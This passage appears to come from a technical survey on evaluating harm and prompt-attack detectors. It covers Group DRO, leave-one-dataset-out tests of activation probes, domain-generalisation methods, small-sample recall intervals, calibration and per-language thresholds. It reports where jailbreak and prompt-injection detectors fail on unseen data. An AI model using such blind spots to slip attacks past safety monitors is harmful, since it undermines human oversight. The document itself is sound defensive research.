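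Even a group that appears in the training data can be different at test time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of bird species within the smallest group of an image dataset, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods dropped notably. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* introduces a similar test for toxicity, in which none of the toxic training comments that mention Black people also mention White people, but all of those in the test set do. These changes are similar to a community replacing one code word with another.

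### Twelve harmful examples in language B

Suppose a developer has 45,000 harmless and 5,000 harmful texts in language A, and 5,000 harmless and 12 harmful texts in language B. In ordinary training, the 12 harmful texts in language B carry 0.02% of the total weight. Group DRO starts by giving each of the four groups 25% of the weight.

Suppose also that early in training the average loss is 2.0 on harmful texts in B, 0.3 on harmful texts in A and 0.05 on each harmless group. A loss of 2.0 means that the classifier typically gives the correct label a probability of about 14%. With η = 0.01, and with these losses held constant for simplicity, the weights change as follows:

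| Draws from each group | Weight of "harmful, language B" | Weight of the other three groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 100 | 68% | 32% |
| 200 | 93% | 7% |
| 300 | 99% | 1% |

After 200 draws, each of the 12 texts has more than 4,000 times the weight it would have in ordinary training, and the classifier has trained on each one about 17 times. This is how Group DRO is supposed to work, because errors on the group now have a large effect on training.

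But a large model has enough parameters to learn a separate rule for each of the 12 texts instead of learning what they have in common. It could recognize one by an unusual street name, another by a misspelling and a third by a particular username. Its loss on the group might then fall to 0.001, even though none of these rules would catch a new message.

Under group DRO, this counts as success, so the group's weight stops growing. The other groups have higher losses, so their weights slowly catch up. If those losses stayed the same, harmful texts in A would have the largest weight after about 1,100 more draws from each group.

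A classifier that had learned to recognize the harm would also have a loss of about 0.001 on the 12 texts. One of the two might catch 95% of new cases and the other 5%, even though their training losses were about the same. If the training data contained no harmful texts in B, the group would not exist and Group DRO would have no loss to reduce for it.

Sagawa and colleagues found that models can memorise much larger groups. They used three datasets:

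- Waterbirds has photographs of water and land birds on artificial backgrounds. The smallest group is 56 waterbirds on land.
- CelebA has photographs of celebrities, which the model classifies by hair colour. The smallest group is 1,387 blond men.
- MultiNLI has pairs of sentences, and the model judges whether one follows from the other. The smallest group is 1,521 pairs in which it does and which contain a word like "never".

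On CelebA, ERM and Group DRO each classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group correctly, but only 41.1% of the test examples in the worst group.

### Regularisation and early stopping

The remedy is to prevent the model from fitting the training data perfectly, which Sagawa and colleagues tried in two ways. An L2 penalty discourages large parameters by adding a constant times the sum of the squared parameters to the loss. Early stopping ends training after a few passes through the data. The table shows worst-group test accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets.

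| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM, standard settings | 60.0% (97.3%) | 41.1% (94.8%) | 65.7% (82.5%) |
| Group DRO, standard settings | 76.9% (97.4%) | 41.1% (94.7%) | 66.4% (82.0%) |
| ERM, early stopping | 6.7% (93.8%) | 25.0% (94.6%) | 66.0% (82.8%) |
| Group DRO, strong L2 penalty | 84.6% (96.6%) | 86.7% (93.5%) | no improvement |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 86.0% (93.2%) | 88.3% (91.8%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

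Early stopping more than doubled Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on CelebA. But it greatly reduced ERM's worst-group accuracy on both image datasets, because a model that can't fit all its training data makes more errors on small groups unless training gives them extra weight. Neither limiting memorisation nor giving small groups extra weight is enough on its own.

Sagawa and colleagues found that training for the group with the highest error lowered average accuracy by 1 to 3 points compared with early-stopped ERM. On Waterbirds, the loss was 4.1 points compared with ERM at standard settings. For an operator who checks millions of harmless posts, losing even one point could mean many extra false alarms.

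Only early stopping helped on MultiNLI, the one text dataset. A stronger L2 penalty on BERT left worst-group accuracy the same or lowered it. Giving each group a fixed weight to compensate for its size didn't help either. After similar tuning, worst-group accuracy was 64.8% with these weights, 66.4% with ERM and 77.7% with Group DRO.

Sagawa and colleagues also tested an adjustment that adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant the developer chooses. This raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5% but lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the adjustment would add 0.58 to the loss for the 12 harmful texts in B and 0.01 for the 45,000 harmless texts in A. Group DRO would therefore keep giving the 12 texts heavy weight even after the classifier had memorised them, but the adjustment would not supply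 any new examples of the harm.

None of these experiments had a group as small as 12 texts. The developer must also decide when to stop training. Sagawa and colleagues, in their tuned comparison, chose the point where worst-group accuracy on validation data was highest. If the developer set aside four of the 12 texts for validation, only eight would remain for training, and each validation text would change the measured recall by 25 percentage points.

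## A trial of seven methods on prompt-attack detectors

All the groups in CivilComments appear in its training data, so it can't show whether these methods help with a domain missing from training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested that case on detectors of prompt attacks, which include harmful requests, jailbreaks that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and prompt injections hidden in emails or tool outputs. The detectors did much worse on datasets absent from training, and none of the seven methods tested came close to fixing this.

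### Leave-one-dataset-out testing

The study uses 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts in total, 47% of them malicious. Fomin merged the smallest dataset into another with the same task, which left 17 for testing. Six contain only malicious prompts, five only harmless ones, and six both. The detectors are linear probes, specifically logistic regressions on a language model's activations at the last token of the user's message.

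Developers usually test such probes with five-fold cross-validation. They shuffle all the prompts, divide them into five parts, train on four and test on the fifth, and repeat this until each part has served as the test set. Every dataset appears in both training and testing, so a probe can score well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. For example, it could learn to label anything resembling an Enron email as harmless and anything in the style of AdvBench as malicious. Giving each prompt the more common label in its dataset would be correct for about 90% of the prompts.

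Leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) testing takes away this advantage:

1. Set one dataset aside.
2. Train a probe on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset set aside.
4. Repeat until every dataset has been left out once.

A dataset is only a stand-in for a domain. Fomin cautions that if several datasets were built the same way, LODO will still overstate how well a detector would work in use.

### How far the scores fall

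Fomin compared the two tests on four language models:

| Model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, LODO | Reported gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The AUCs in the last row actually differ by 16.9 points, so one of the figures is slightly off. The LODO scores may also be a little too high, because Fomin chose the layer and token position for each model by LODO accuracy. On the other hand, the LODO AUC could be too low, because it pools scores from 17 separately trained probes. If their scores are on different scales, the pooled AUC can fall even when each probe ranks its own test prompts well.

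Measuring accuracy on each dataset separately avoids the pooling problem. On the six datasets with official test sets, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 14 points of accuracy when the rest of the dataset was missing from training, with losses ranging from 1.2 to 25.4 points. The average loss was still 11.8 points on the four datasets that contain both malicious and harmless prompts, so single-class datasets can't fully explain the drop.

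Results vary widely between datasets. This table gives the share of each dataset's prompts that probes on two Llama models classified correctly under LODO. The figures are recall, except for BIPIA, where 5% of the prompts are harmless.

| Dataset left out | Content | 8B, layer 31 | 8B, layer 25 | 70B, layer 79 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | Direct harmful requests | 90.8% | 89.2% | 98.5% |
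| HarmBench | Harmful requests, some with context | 42.8% | 44.5% | 51.7% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 79.4% | 75.4% | 94.6% |
| Yanismiraoui | Jailbreaks in several languages | 55.8% | 50.7% | 77.5% |
| LLMail | Injections in emails | 71.4% | 72.1% | 61.5% (299 prompts) |
| InjecAgent | Injections in tool outputs | 98.9% | 100.0% | 64.8% |
| BIPIA | Injections in emails, code and tables | 63.1% | 14.2% | 42.1% |

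The probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the InjecAgent attacks, but the one on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none, despite its cross-validation AUC of 0.998. A developer who relied on cross-validation would have had no warning of this failure. A larger model doesn't reliably help, since the probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama did worse on InjecAgent than the one on the 8-billion-parameter Llama.

Some of these misses come from the threshold, which was 0.5 throughout. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 across datasets, and a developer without examples from the new dataset couldn't have known which to use. For BIPIA, the probe's AUC was only 0.655, so no threshold would have worked well.

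These results don't isolate the effect of language. The study doesn't break down its results on the multilingual Yanismiraoui set by language, and the low recall could be due to the style of the attacks.

In LODO, the remaining datasets may still contain the same kind of attack, so Fomin also left out whole categories. Detection of harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when both AdvBench and HarmBench were missing from training. This is the closest the study comes to testing a harm with no training examples. Leaving out a category didn't always have a large effect, as accuracy fell by only 1.0 point on jailbreaks and 0.7 on indirect injections.

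Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found a similar drop in detectors that count words and characters. They trained these detectors on four sources of jailbreaks and tested them on five others, and every detector had an F1 below 0.43. Since 97% of the test prompts were attacks, that implies a recall of roughly 28% or less. The detectors confidently labelled 72% of the attacks harmless, so a system that passes only uncertain cases to a stronger model would not have checked them.

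Fomin works at Zenity, a security company, and presents probes more favourably against existing guards than the paper's data support. Fomin claims that probes catch more indirect injections than Meta's Prompt Guard 2 at the same false-positive rate, but at a rate of 0.4%, the probe caught 20.5% and Prompt Guard 37.3%. The probe did beat Llama Guard on indirect injections, catching 60.4% to Llama Guard's 27.4% at a false-positive rate of 3.0%, although Llama Guard caught far more plainly harmful requests (97.4% versus 63.9%).

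### Do the probes recognise the dataset?

Fomin trained a second classifier to name the dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the same activations as the harm probe, and 96.6% of the time using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly zero values, each meant to represent one concept. A harm probe could therefore use information about which dataset a prompt came from, though this doesn't prove that it does.

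Fomin then looked for features whose role in the harm probe depends on a single dataset. The retention score compares a feature's weight w in a probe trained on everything with its weight after each dataset is left out:

retention = lowest value of (w without dataset i) / w, over all datasets i

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 in the full probe. Its weight is 1.9 without Enron, 1.8 without AdvBench and 0.06 without the Jayavibhav dataset. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.03, so the retention is 0.03. One real feature lost 97% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out.

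With a cut-off of 0.5, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights in Llama-3.1-8B (28%) count as shortcuts, as do 22 of 50 (44%) in Gemma. For Llama, the share drops to 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and rises to 56% with 0.7.

The retention score has a serious problem with harms confined to one domain. If a caste slur occurs in only one dataset, a feature that represents it will lose nearly all its weight when that dataset is left out. The feature would then be classed as a shortcut, even though the slur is a real sign of harm. Fomin also uses retention to choose which features to show when explaining why the probe flagged a prompt, so the slur would rank lower in those explanations.

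Removing the 14 Llama features only lowered the mean AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866, probably because other features carry the same information. Fomin therefore doesn't claim that the shortcuts cause the gap between cross-validation and LODO.

The projection test removes more. Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best distinguish the datasets and subtracted each prompt's component along every one of them. If v₁ to v₁₆ are these directions (at right angles to one another and of length 1) and h is the activation, the new activation is:

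h′ = h − (h · v₁)v₁ − … − (h · v₁₆)v₁₆

Removing these directions lowered LODO accuracy by 1.75 points, but it should have raised accuracy if the probe had used them only to recognise datasets. The effect differed by dataset, with a gain of 21.4 points on LLMail and a loss of 34.4 on InjecAgent. When Fomin removed 16 random directions instead, LODO accuracy changed by an average of only 0.02 points over ten repeats.

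Fomin concludes that the directions that identify datasets partly overlap with those that identify attacks. That is probably right for these data, but the benchmark may have created much of the overlap. A classifier can distinguish Enron from AdvBench by separating harmless prompts from malicious ones. The directions it uses could therefore partly represent harm, even if the language model represented harm and style separately. A benchmark with both kinds of prompt in every dataset, in equal proportions, would be a better test.

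*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026), which tested 15 publicly released detectors, provides better evidence that detectors learn the form of their training data. One of them, PIGuard, was trained on data that included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs. It caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA at a false-positive rate of 1%, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents using tools.

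PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 InjecAgent attacks, but only as short prompts. When Liu placed the attacks inside tool outputs, PIGuard detected 52.1% of those it had trained on and 55.8% of those it hadn't. Training on an attack's wording apparently didn't help once the surrounding text changed. The best detector on AgentDojo hadn't trained on any data from the benchmarks Liu used, but it had trained on text in the format that agents see.

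### The seven remedies

Fomin tried six remedies on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B. The changes are in percentage points of LODO performance:

| Remedy | What it does | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DANN | Trains features that make the datasets hard to tell apart | +0.4 |
| Projection | Removes the 16 directions that best distinguish the datasets | −1.75 |
| Weighting by 1/n | Gives each dataset the same total weight, where n is its size | −1.0 |
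| Weighting by 1/√n | Gives smaller datasets more weight, but less than full equality | −0.5 |
| Category weighting | Balances the kinds of attack instead of the datasets | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Balances malicious and harmless prompts within each dataset, or overall | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Removing shortcuts (Gemma) | Sets the 22 features with low retention to zero | +0.7 |

Fomin compares these changes with the 8.4-point gap in AUC, although they appear to be changes in accuracy. They look even smaller next to the average accuracy loss of 14 points on the six datasets with official test sets.

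DANN gained 13 points on BIPIA and lost 9 on Mosscap, changes that partly cancel out in its average. Its results also varied between training runs. Fomin found no settings that both raised overall accuracy and gave stable results, but doesn't rule out that some exist.

The single-class datasets make this task almost impossible for DANN, because perfect alignment would force the probe to flag the same share of prompts in an all-malicious dataset as in an all-harmless one.

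DANN and the projection both depend on the classifier being able to discard information about the domain while keeping information about harm. This fails when the domain itself predicts the label, as it does for most of these datasets and for a harm confined to one language. The weighting methods don't depend on this, but they only change how much each example counts. Weighting by 1/n makes each of the 546 prompts in the smallest remaining mixed dataset count 27 times as much as a BIPIA prompt, but it adds no information about the dataset left out.

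The trial is a limited test of the methods. Fomin describes the tuning as reasonable but not exhaustive, and the original probe already used class balancing, so that remedy could add little. The seven methods did not include IRM or Group DRO. The results are also specific to linear probes on fixed activations, whereas DANN was designed to train the features themselves. David and Fomin later raised LODO scores by adding a suffix to each prompt, a remedy covered in a later section.

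### The same question in image classification

Special methods had already failed to beat ordinary training in a much larger comparison. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) trained 45,900 neural networks on seven image datasets, leaving out one domain at a time, such as sketches or photographs from one location. They tried 20 random choices of settings for every method and repeated the whole study three times.

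They also compared three ways of choosing the settings. The first uses held-out data from the training domains, and the second leaves out each training domain in turn. The third uses data from the test domain, which a developer wouldn't have. These are the average accuracies for ERM and the methods described earlier:

| Method | Training domains | Leaving out a domain | Test domain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
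| ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 63.9% | 69.1% |
| DANN | 66.4% | 61.2% | 68.2% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| Group DRO | 65.5% | 61.8% | 68.4% |

No method beat ERM by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. This was still true in the conference version, where Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz expanded the comparison from nine methods to fourteen. They attribute ERM's strong results to a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

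IRM's accuracy on the coloured digits used to demonstrate it depends heavily on how its settings are chosen. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the test domain, which IRM was supposed to handle unseen, IRM was 70.2% accurate and ERM 58.5%. When they used data from the training domains only, IRM lost its advantage, with 51.8% accuracy against 52.0% for ERM.

Leaving out a domain was the worst way to choose settings in this study, though most of the difference came from the coloured digits. Settings that do well on average across the domains a developer has left out may therefore not be the best ones for the next domain. This isn't an argument against using LODO as a test.

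### Recent tests on text

Results on text are more mixed. Harkare, Suresh Babu and Kulkarni (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification*, used DANN, IRM, Group DRO and Fish to train classifiers on three sources of positive and negative texts, then tested them on a fourth. When the fourth source was film, product or hotel reviews, each method's F1 score differed by no more than 0.034 between training and test sources. When it was tweets, F1 fell by 0.238 to 0.264, to about 0.7 for all four methods.

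All four special methods left a large gap when the new domain looked very different from the training sources, even though every dataset was balanced between positive and negative texts. The experiment doesn't show whether these methods beat ERM, because Harkare and colleagues trained their ordinary classifiers on one source at a time and the special methods on three.

IRM did much better in a test reported in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026). Like Fomin's probes, the classifiers were linear and used the activations of a fixed language model. The researchers created shortcuts in book reviews, news articles and film descriptions using three designs, one of which inserted words that tended to match the label. In two of the three designs, the shortcut agreed with the label for 70% of examples in one training domain, 90% in the other and none in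 the test domain.

IRM was more accurate than ERM in all nine combinations of shortcut and dataset, by 6.9 to 58.1 points. The largest gap was in a test on film genres, where ERM was 14.7% accurate and IRM 72.8%. On data resembling the training domains, IRM was less accurate by 2.2 to 11.7 points. IRM also helped with a naturally occurring shortcut, the link between gender and profession in biographies, where it raised average accuracy from 43.4% to 78.8%, although the researchers resampled the data to control the shortcut's strength.

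The gain nearly vanished when the shortcut was itself meaningful. Grunenwald and colleagues added one film star's name usually to positive reviews and another's usually to negative ones. A moderate IRM penalty raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%. A penalty ten times as large made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

These results are good evidence that IRM can work on text when the strength of the shortcut varies between training domains but the class balance doesn't. Grunenwald and colleagues point out that if the shortcut is equally strong in both domains, IRM can't detect it and does no better than ERM. They kept the classes balanced in their main experiments. In Fomin's datasets, the share of malicious prompts ranges from 0% to 100%, so IRM's success on balanced texts gives little reason to expect that it would have closed the gap there.

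## Testing a detector where harmful examples are few

Leaving out whole datasets, as Fomin did, can still hide a failure on one kind of harm. A sharper test covers one behaviour in one domain, such as fake job offers in Swahili. A developer can run it as follows:

1. Write down what counts as the behaviour, together with people who know the domain.
2. Collect harmful cases from the domain, along with harmless texts that resemble them, such as real job adverts in Swahili.
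3. Decide what to leave out of training, and delete near-copies of the test cases from the training data.
4. Train the detector and fix its threshold without looking at the test cases.
5. Run the detector and report how many harmful cases it caught out of how many, with an interval for recall and the false-positive rate on the harmless texts.

### What to leave out of training

The same 30 test cases can answer different questions, depending on what the detector saw in training.

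| Left out of training | Training still includes | What recall shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the test cases | Other fake job offers in Swahili | Whether the detector finds more of a harm it has examples of |
| The combination (all fake job offers in Swahili) | Fake job offers in other languages and other harms in Swahili | Whether detection of the behaviour carries over to a language the detector was trained on |
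| The domain (all Swahili texts) | Fake job offers in other languages | Whether detection carries over to a language with no safety data |
| The behaviour (fake job offers in every language) | Other harms in Swahili and elsewhere | Whether the detector flags a kind of harm it has no examples of |

Leave-one-dataset-out testing removes a domain from the training data. If recall is low when the detector is trained without any Swahili, but high when only Swahili examples of this fraud are left out, the developer needs Swahili data but not necessarily those examples.

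When a harm is confined to one domain, some of these choices have the same effect. Caste abuse in Hindi may have no counterpart in the other training languages, so leaving it out would remove all examples of the behaviour. Leaving out all Hindi texts would remove both the behaviour and the language, and low recall could then result from the absence of either.

Leaving the combination out of the training data can also teach the detector to judge texts by their language. If fake job offers were the only harmful texts in Swahili, removing them could teach the detector that all Swahili texts are safe, and its low recall would then be partly due to the test's design. The training data should therefore keep some other harmful Swahili texts.

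A developer can also simulate a confined harm by taking one that occurs in many languages or contexts and limiting its training examples to one of them. *Domain Generalization for Domain-Linked Classes* (Kaai, Hossain and Rambhatla, 2023) did this with images, restricting some classes of object to a single training domain, such as sketches, and testing the classifier on a domain left out of training. Existing methods did much worse on these classes than on classes that appeared in several training domains. For text, a developer could delete fake job offers from the training data in every language except Swahili, then test in English, where cases are plentiful. This probably underestimates the difficulty of detecting a truly local harm, because the underlying language model was trained on text about job scams in many languages.

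### What 30 cases can show

Suppose the detector catches 24 of 30 harmful cases. Its measured recall is 80%, but another 30 cases would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true recall. If p is the measured recall, n the number of cases and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Cases caught | 95% interval for recall |
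| --- | --- |
| 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |
| 24 of 30 | 63% to 90% |
| 80 of 100 | 71% to 87% |
| 240 of 300 | 75% to 84% |

Thirty harmful cases are enough to identify a very poor detector. If it caught only 6, the confidence interval for its detection rate would run from 10% to 37%, and an operator could reject it without more data. But 30 cases can't distinguish a mediocre detector from a good one.

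A detector that catches all 30 harmful examples in a test could still have a miss rate of nearly 10%. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n cases is (1 − m)^n, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. To show at the same 5% level that the detector misses less than 1% of harmful cases, a developer would need about 300 cases and no misses.

Both calculations assume that the cases are independent. If the 30 messages come from five fraudsters who each sent six similar ones, the detector will tend to catch or miss a fraudster's messages together. With a correlation of 0.5 between messages from the same person, the 30 cases carry about as much information as nine independent ones.

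Testing many combinations also makes it more likely that at least one will score low by chance. Suppose a detector has a true recall of 80% everywhere and a developer tests 50 combinations with 30 cases each. There is a 73% chance that the detector will catch 19 or fewer cases in at least one combination, a measured recall of 63% or less. The developer should retest the worst combinations with new cases before concluding that the detector performs worse on them.

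Finding 30 cases may be harder than interpreting them. If one post in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample needs about 300,000 posts to yield 30 harmful ones on average, and about 395,000 for a 95% chance of at least 30. At 30 seconds per post, labelling 300,000 would take 2,500 hours. The 20,000 tweets that Tonneau and colleagues labelled for each language or country would contain about two cases of a harm this rare.

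### Sampling by the detector's score

Testers can label far fewer posts if they sample more heavily from those a classifier scores as likely to be harmful and correct for this afterwards. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) proposes dividing posts into bands by score and labelling a random sample from each. Each harmful post in the sample gets a weight equal to the number of posts in its band divided by the number labelled from that band. The estimated recall is the total weight of the harmful posts that the detector flagged, divided by the total weight of all the harmful posts in the sample.

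*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) compared the two approaches on a classifier of text about firms, repeating each 1,000 times. The recall estimates varied much less with 60 texts from each of ten bands (a spread of 0.014) than with random samples (0.034).

Other versions don't need bands. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) includes a method that draws each item with a probability proportional to a power of its score, such as the square root. A post that scores 0.81 is then 90 times as likely to enter the sample as one that scores 0.0001. With a power of 0.25, it is only about nine times as likely, so more of the labelled posts have low scores. *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies* (2020) uses a weighted sample to find the highest threshold that meets a recall target.

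All these methods work badly when the classifier gives harmful posts very low scores. Take a million posts, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector that flags every score of 0.5 or more. Its true recall is 60%. The developer labels 1,000 posts from each of three bands:

| Score | Posts | Harmful posts | Harmful posts expected in the sample | Weight of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 or more | 2,000 | 60 | 30 | 2 |
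| 0.1 to 0.5 | 20,000 | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Below 0.1 | 978,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 978 |

About 98% of the time, the sample from the lowest band contains no harmful posts. If the other two bands yield the expected counts in the table, the developer then estimates recall at 60/80, or 75%. In the remaining 2% of samples, the lowest band contributes one harmful post with a weight of 978, and the estimate drops to about 6%.

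*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy"* points out that a poor classifier makes the method less efficient but cannot bias it. This means the estimated number of harmful posts is correct on average over many samples, but the developer has only one sample, which will probably contain none of the worst misses. By the 3/n rule, if a sample of 1,000 posts from the lowest band contains no harmful ones, the band could still contain about 2,900. The developer would have to label about 136,000 posts there for a 95% chance of finding even one of the 20.

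The guarantee also fails if some posts can never enter the sample. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) states that every item in the population must have a nonzero chance of selection. A system that saves only posts above some score for review violates this condition, and reweighting cannot correct for the posts it discarded.

A better approach is to define some bands without using the detector. Suppose Swahili speakers list expressions that fraudsters use, and 5,000 posts in the lowest band contain at least one, including 15 of that band's 20 harmful posts. Labelling 1,000 of these 5,000 would yield about three harmful posts, each with a weight of 5. The estimated recall would be 60/95, or 63%, close to the true 60%. The sample still can't reveal expressions that nobody listed.

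### Matched translations

Even with enough cases, a lower recall in Swahili than in English may only mean that the Swahili cases were harder. Matched translations remove this difference in difficulty by giving the detector the same text in both languages. A placebo, such as the altered spacing that Demirkiran and Ernstberger used, shows how many verdicts would have changed even without translation.

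Matching also makes small samples more informative. Suppose a detector catches 27 of 30 cases in English and 21 of 30 in Swahili. If the two sets contain different cases, a detector with equal recall in both languages would show a difference at least this large about 10% of the time. If the sets contain the same cases, and the results differ only on six that the detector caught in English but missed in Swahili, that probability falls to 3%.

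The test depends on the quality of the translations, and it measures only the effect of language. To include fraud aimed at Swahili speakers, the developer can start with Swahili messages and translate them into English, instead of the other way round.

### Calibration in each domain

A classifier is calibrated if its scores match the actual frequency of harm, so that 90% of the texts with a score of 0.9 are harmful. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, propose checking this separately in every domain. If f(X) is the score, Y is 1 for harmful texts and 0 for harmless ones, and E is the domain, the condition for every score a and domain e is:

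average of Y, given f(X) = a and E = e, equals a

In one example, a classifier gives some patients at two hospitals a 90% probability of illness. If 85% of these patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at the other, and the two groups are the same size, the score looks calibrated when the groups are pooled. But it overstates the risk at the first hospital and understates it at the second, perhaps because the classifier relies on a shortcut.

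Calibrating a classifier in every training domain is closely related to invariant risk minimisation (IRM). Wald and colleagues show that a classifier calibrated this way satisfies IRM's condition if its score is the representation. They also prove that, in a simplified linear model, a classifier calibrated across enough varied domains cannot rely on shortcut features. The number of domains must exceed twice the number of shortcut features, so ten features would require at least 21 domains. The proof also assumes that positive cases are equally common in every domain.

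A good detector can fail the calibration check when harm rates differ between domains, as they usually do, just as the threatening phrase in the earlier example failed IRM's test. Recall and the false-positive rate don't depend on how common the harm is, so if they stay the same across domains at every threshold but calibration does not, the likely cause is prior shift, which the developer can correct with Bayes' theorem. A useless detector can also pass the check, because one that gives every text its domain's average harm rate is perfectly calibrated.

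Wald and colleagues improved an ERM-trained classifier's accuracy on CivilComments by recalibrating its scores. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 77.0% with a correction fitted to all the validation data together, to 79.0% with a correction aimed at the worst-calibrated domain, and to 80.4% with further training that penalised miscalibration in each domain. They label these figures average group accuracy in their table but describe them as worst-case performance in the text. The first two corrections never reverse the order of two scores, so for yes-or-no decisions they have the same effect as moving the threshold. Most of the gain therefore came from a better threshold rather than from removing shortcuts.

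### One threshold, different error rates

Invented scores can illustrate the effect of a shared threshold. Suppose the scores of harmless and harmful texts each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer sets the threshold at 2.33, which flags 1% of harmless English texts.

| Language | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | AUC | False-positive rate | Recall | Recall with its own 1% threshold |
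| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 0 | 3 | 0.98 | 1.0% | 75% | 75% |
| Swahili | −1 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% | 75% |
| Amharic | 0.5 | 2 | 0.86 | 3.4% | 37% | 20% |

Recall is equally poor in Swahili and Amharic at the shared threshold, but for different reasons. The Swahili scores are all one point too low, so lowering the threshold by one point restores the English results. In Amharic, the detector is worse at ranking harmful texts above harmless ones, and holding false alarms to 1% requires a higher threshold, which lowers recall further.

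Setting a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate takes no harmful examples at all. *Auditing Cross-Lingual Fairness in Language Model Watermarking* (2026) does this for detectors of machine-written text, with this rule:

threshold = the score that only a share α of the negative texts exceed

The rule gives one global threshold if the negative texts (harmless ones, for a harm classifier) come from all languages, and a separate threshold for each language if they are grouped by language. With α = 1%, only about ten of a thousand harmless Swahili texts would score above the threshold, so its value is approximate, but more harmless texts are easy to collect. Without harmful examples, the developer still won't know the classifier's recall.

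Studies of language models on ordinary decision tasks show that a suitable confidence threshold can vary widely between languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested systems that accepted a model's answer only if its confidence was high enough and otherwise deferred the request. The system accepted 72% of one model's correct answers in English and 51% in Swahili. The threshold that kept the error rate among accepted answers at or below 5% ranged from 0.44 to 0.94 across languages.

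*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026) measured how many labelled items are needed to reset such thresholds. With a target of 95% accuracy, 50 labelled items per language gave 93.7% on new items, 200 gave 94.7% and 500 gave 94.9%. But the models then answered fewer questions, 73% overall and 60% in Tamil, compared with 85% in English. Even 500 items would be far too few for a rare harm, because 500 random posts would probably include no harmful ones.

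Checking the threshold itself can reveal failures that an average measure of calibration misses. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) set a threshold on American English to guarantee a level of accuracy, then applied it to the same kinds of request in other languages. Calibration error stayed low, but the guarantee failed in some languages because the threshold left a margin of only about one point of accuracy.

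### Texts that are harder in one language

Psychologists and educational researchers use a related test on translated exams, which checks for differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF if it is easier or harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. In harm detection, the texts are the questions and the languages are the groups. Suppose a set of guards catches 85% of harmful texts in English and 75% in Hausa. If 90% of the guards flag a bomb request in English and 81% flag it in Hausa, the drop is in line with the general decline. If the rate for a fraud message falls from 90% to 30%, the message shows DIF, and something about it in Hausa needs an explanation.

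Such shifts are common in tests of general ability. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 language models translated mathematics problems and exam questions. After allowing for each language's overall difficulty, an average of 48.3% of the mathematics problems and 31.8% of the exam questions were significantly easier or harder than in English. In Swahili, 69% of the exam questions were. A developer can't assume that a translated test item measures the same thing as the original, even in arithmetic.

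A developer can run a simple test for differential item functioning (DIF) without a full statistical model. The developer fits a logistic regression that uses a guard's total score and the language to predict whether the guard catches a given text. If language still helps predict detection among guards with equal total scores, the text shows DIF.

These differential item functioning (DIF) methods all need a reference point, usually a set of "anchor" items that are about equally hard in every language. If most texts become harder to classify in Hausa, the method treats this as the language's general difficulty and flags only the texts that depart from it. DIF can therefore find the harms whose detection worsens most in translation, but it can't show that detection of the rest is unaffected.

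### Refusals in ten languages

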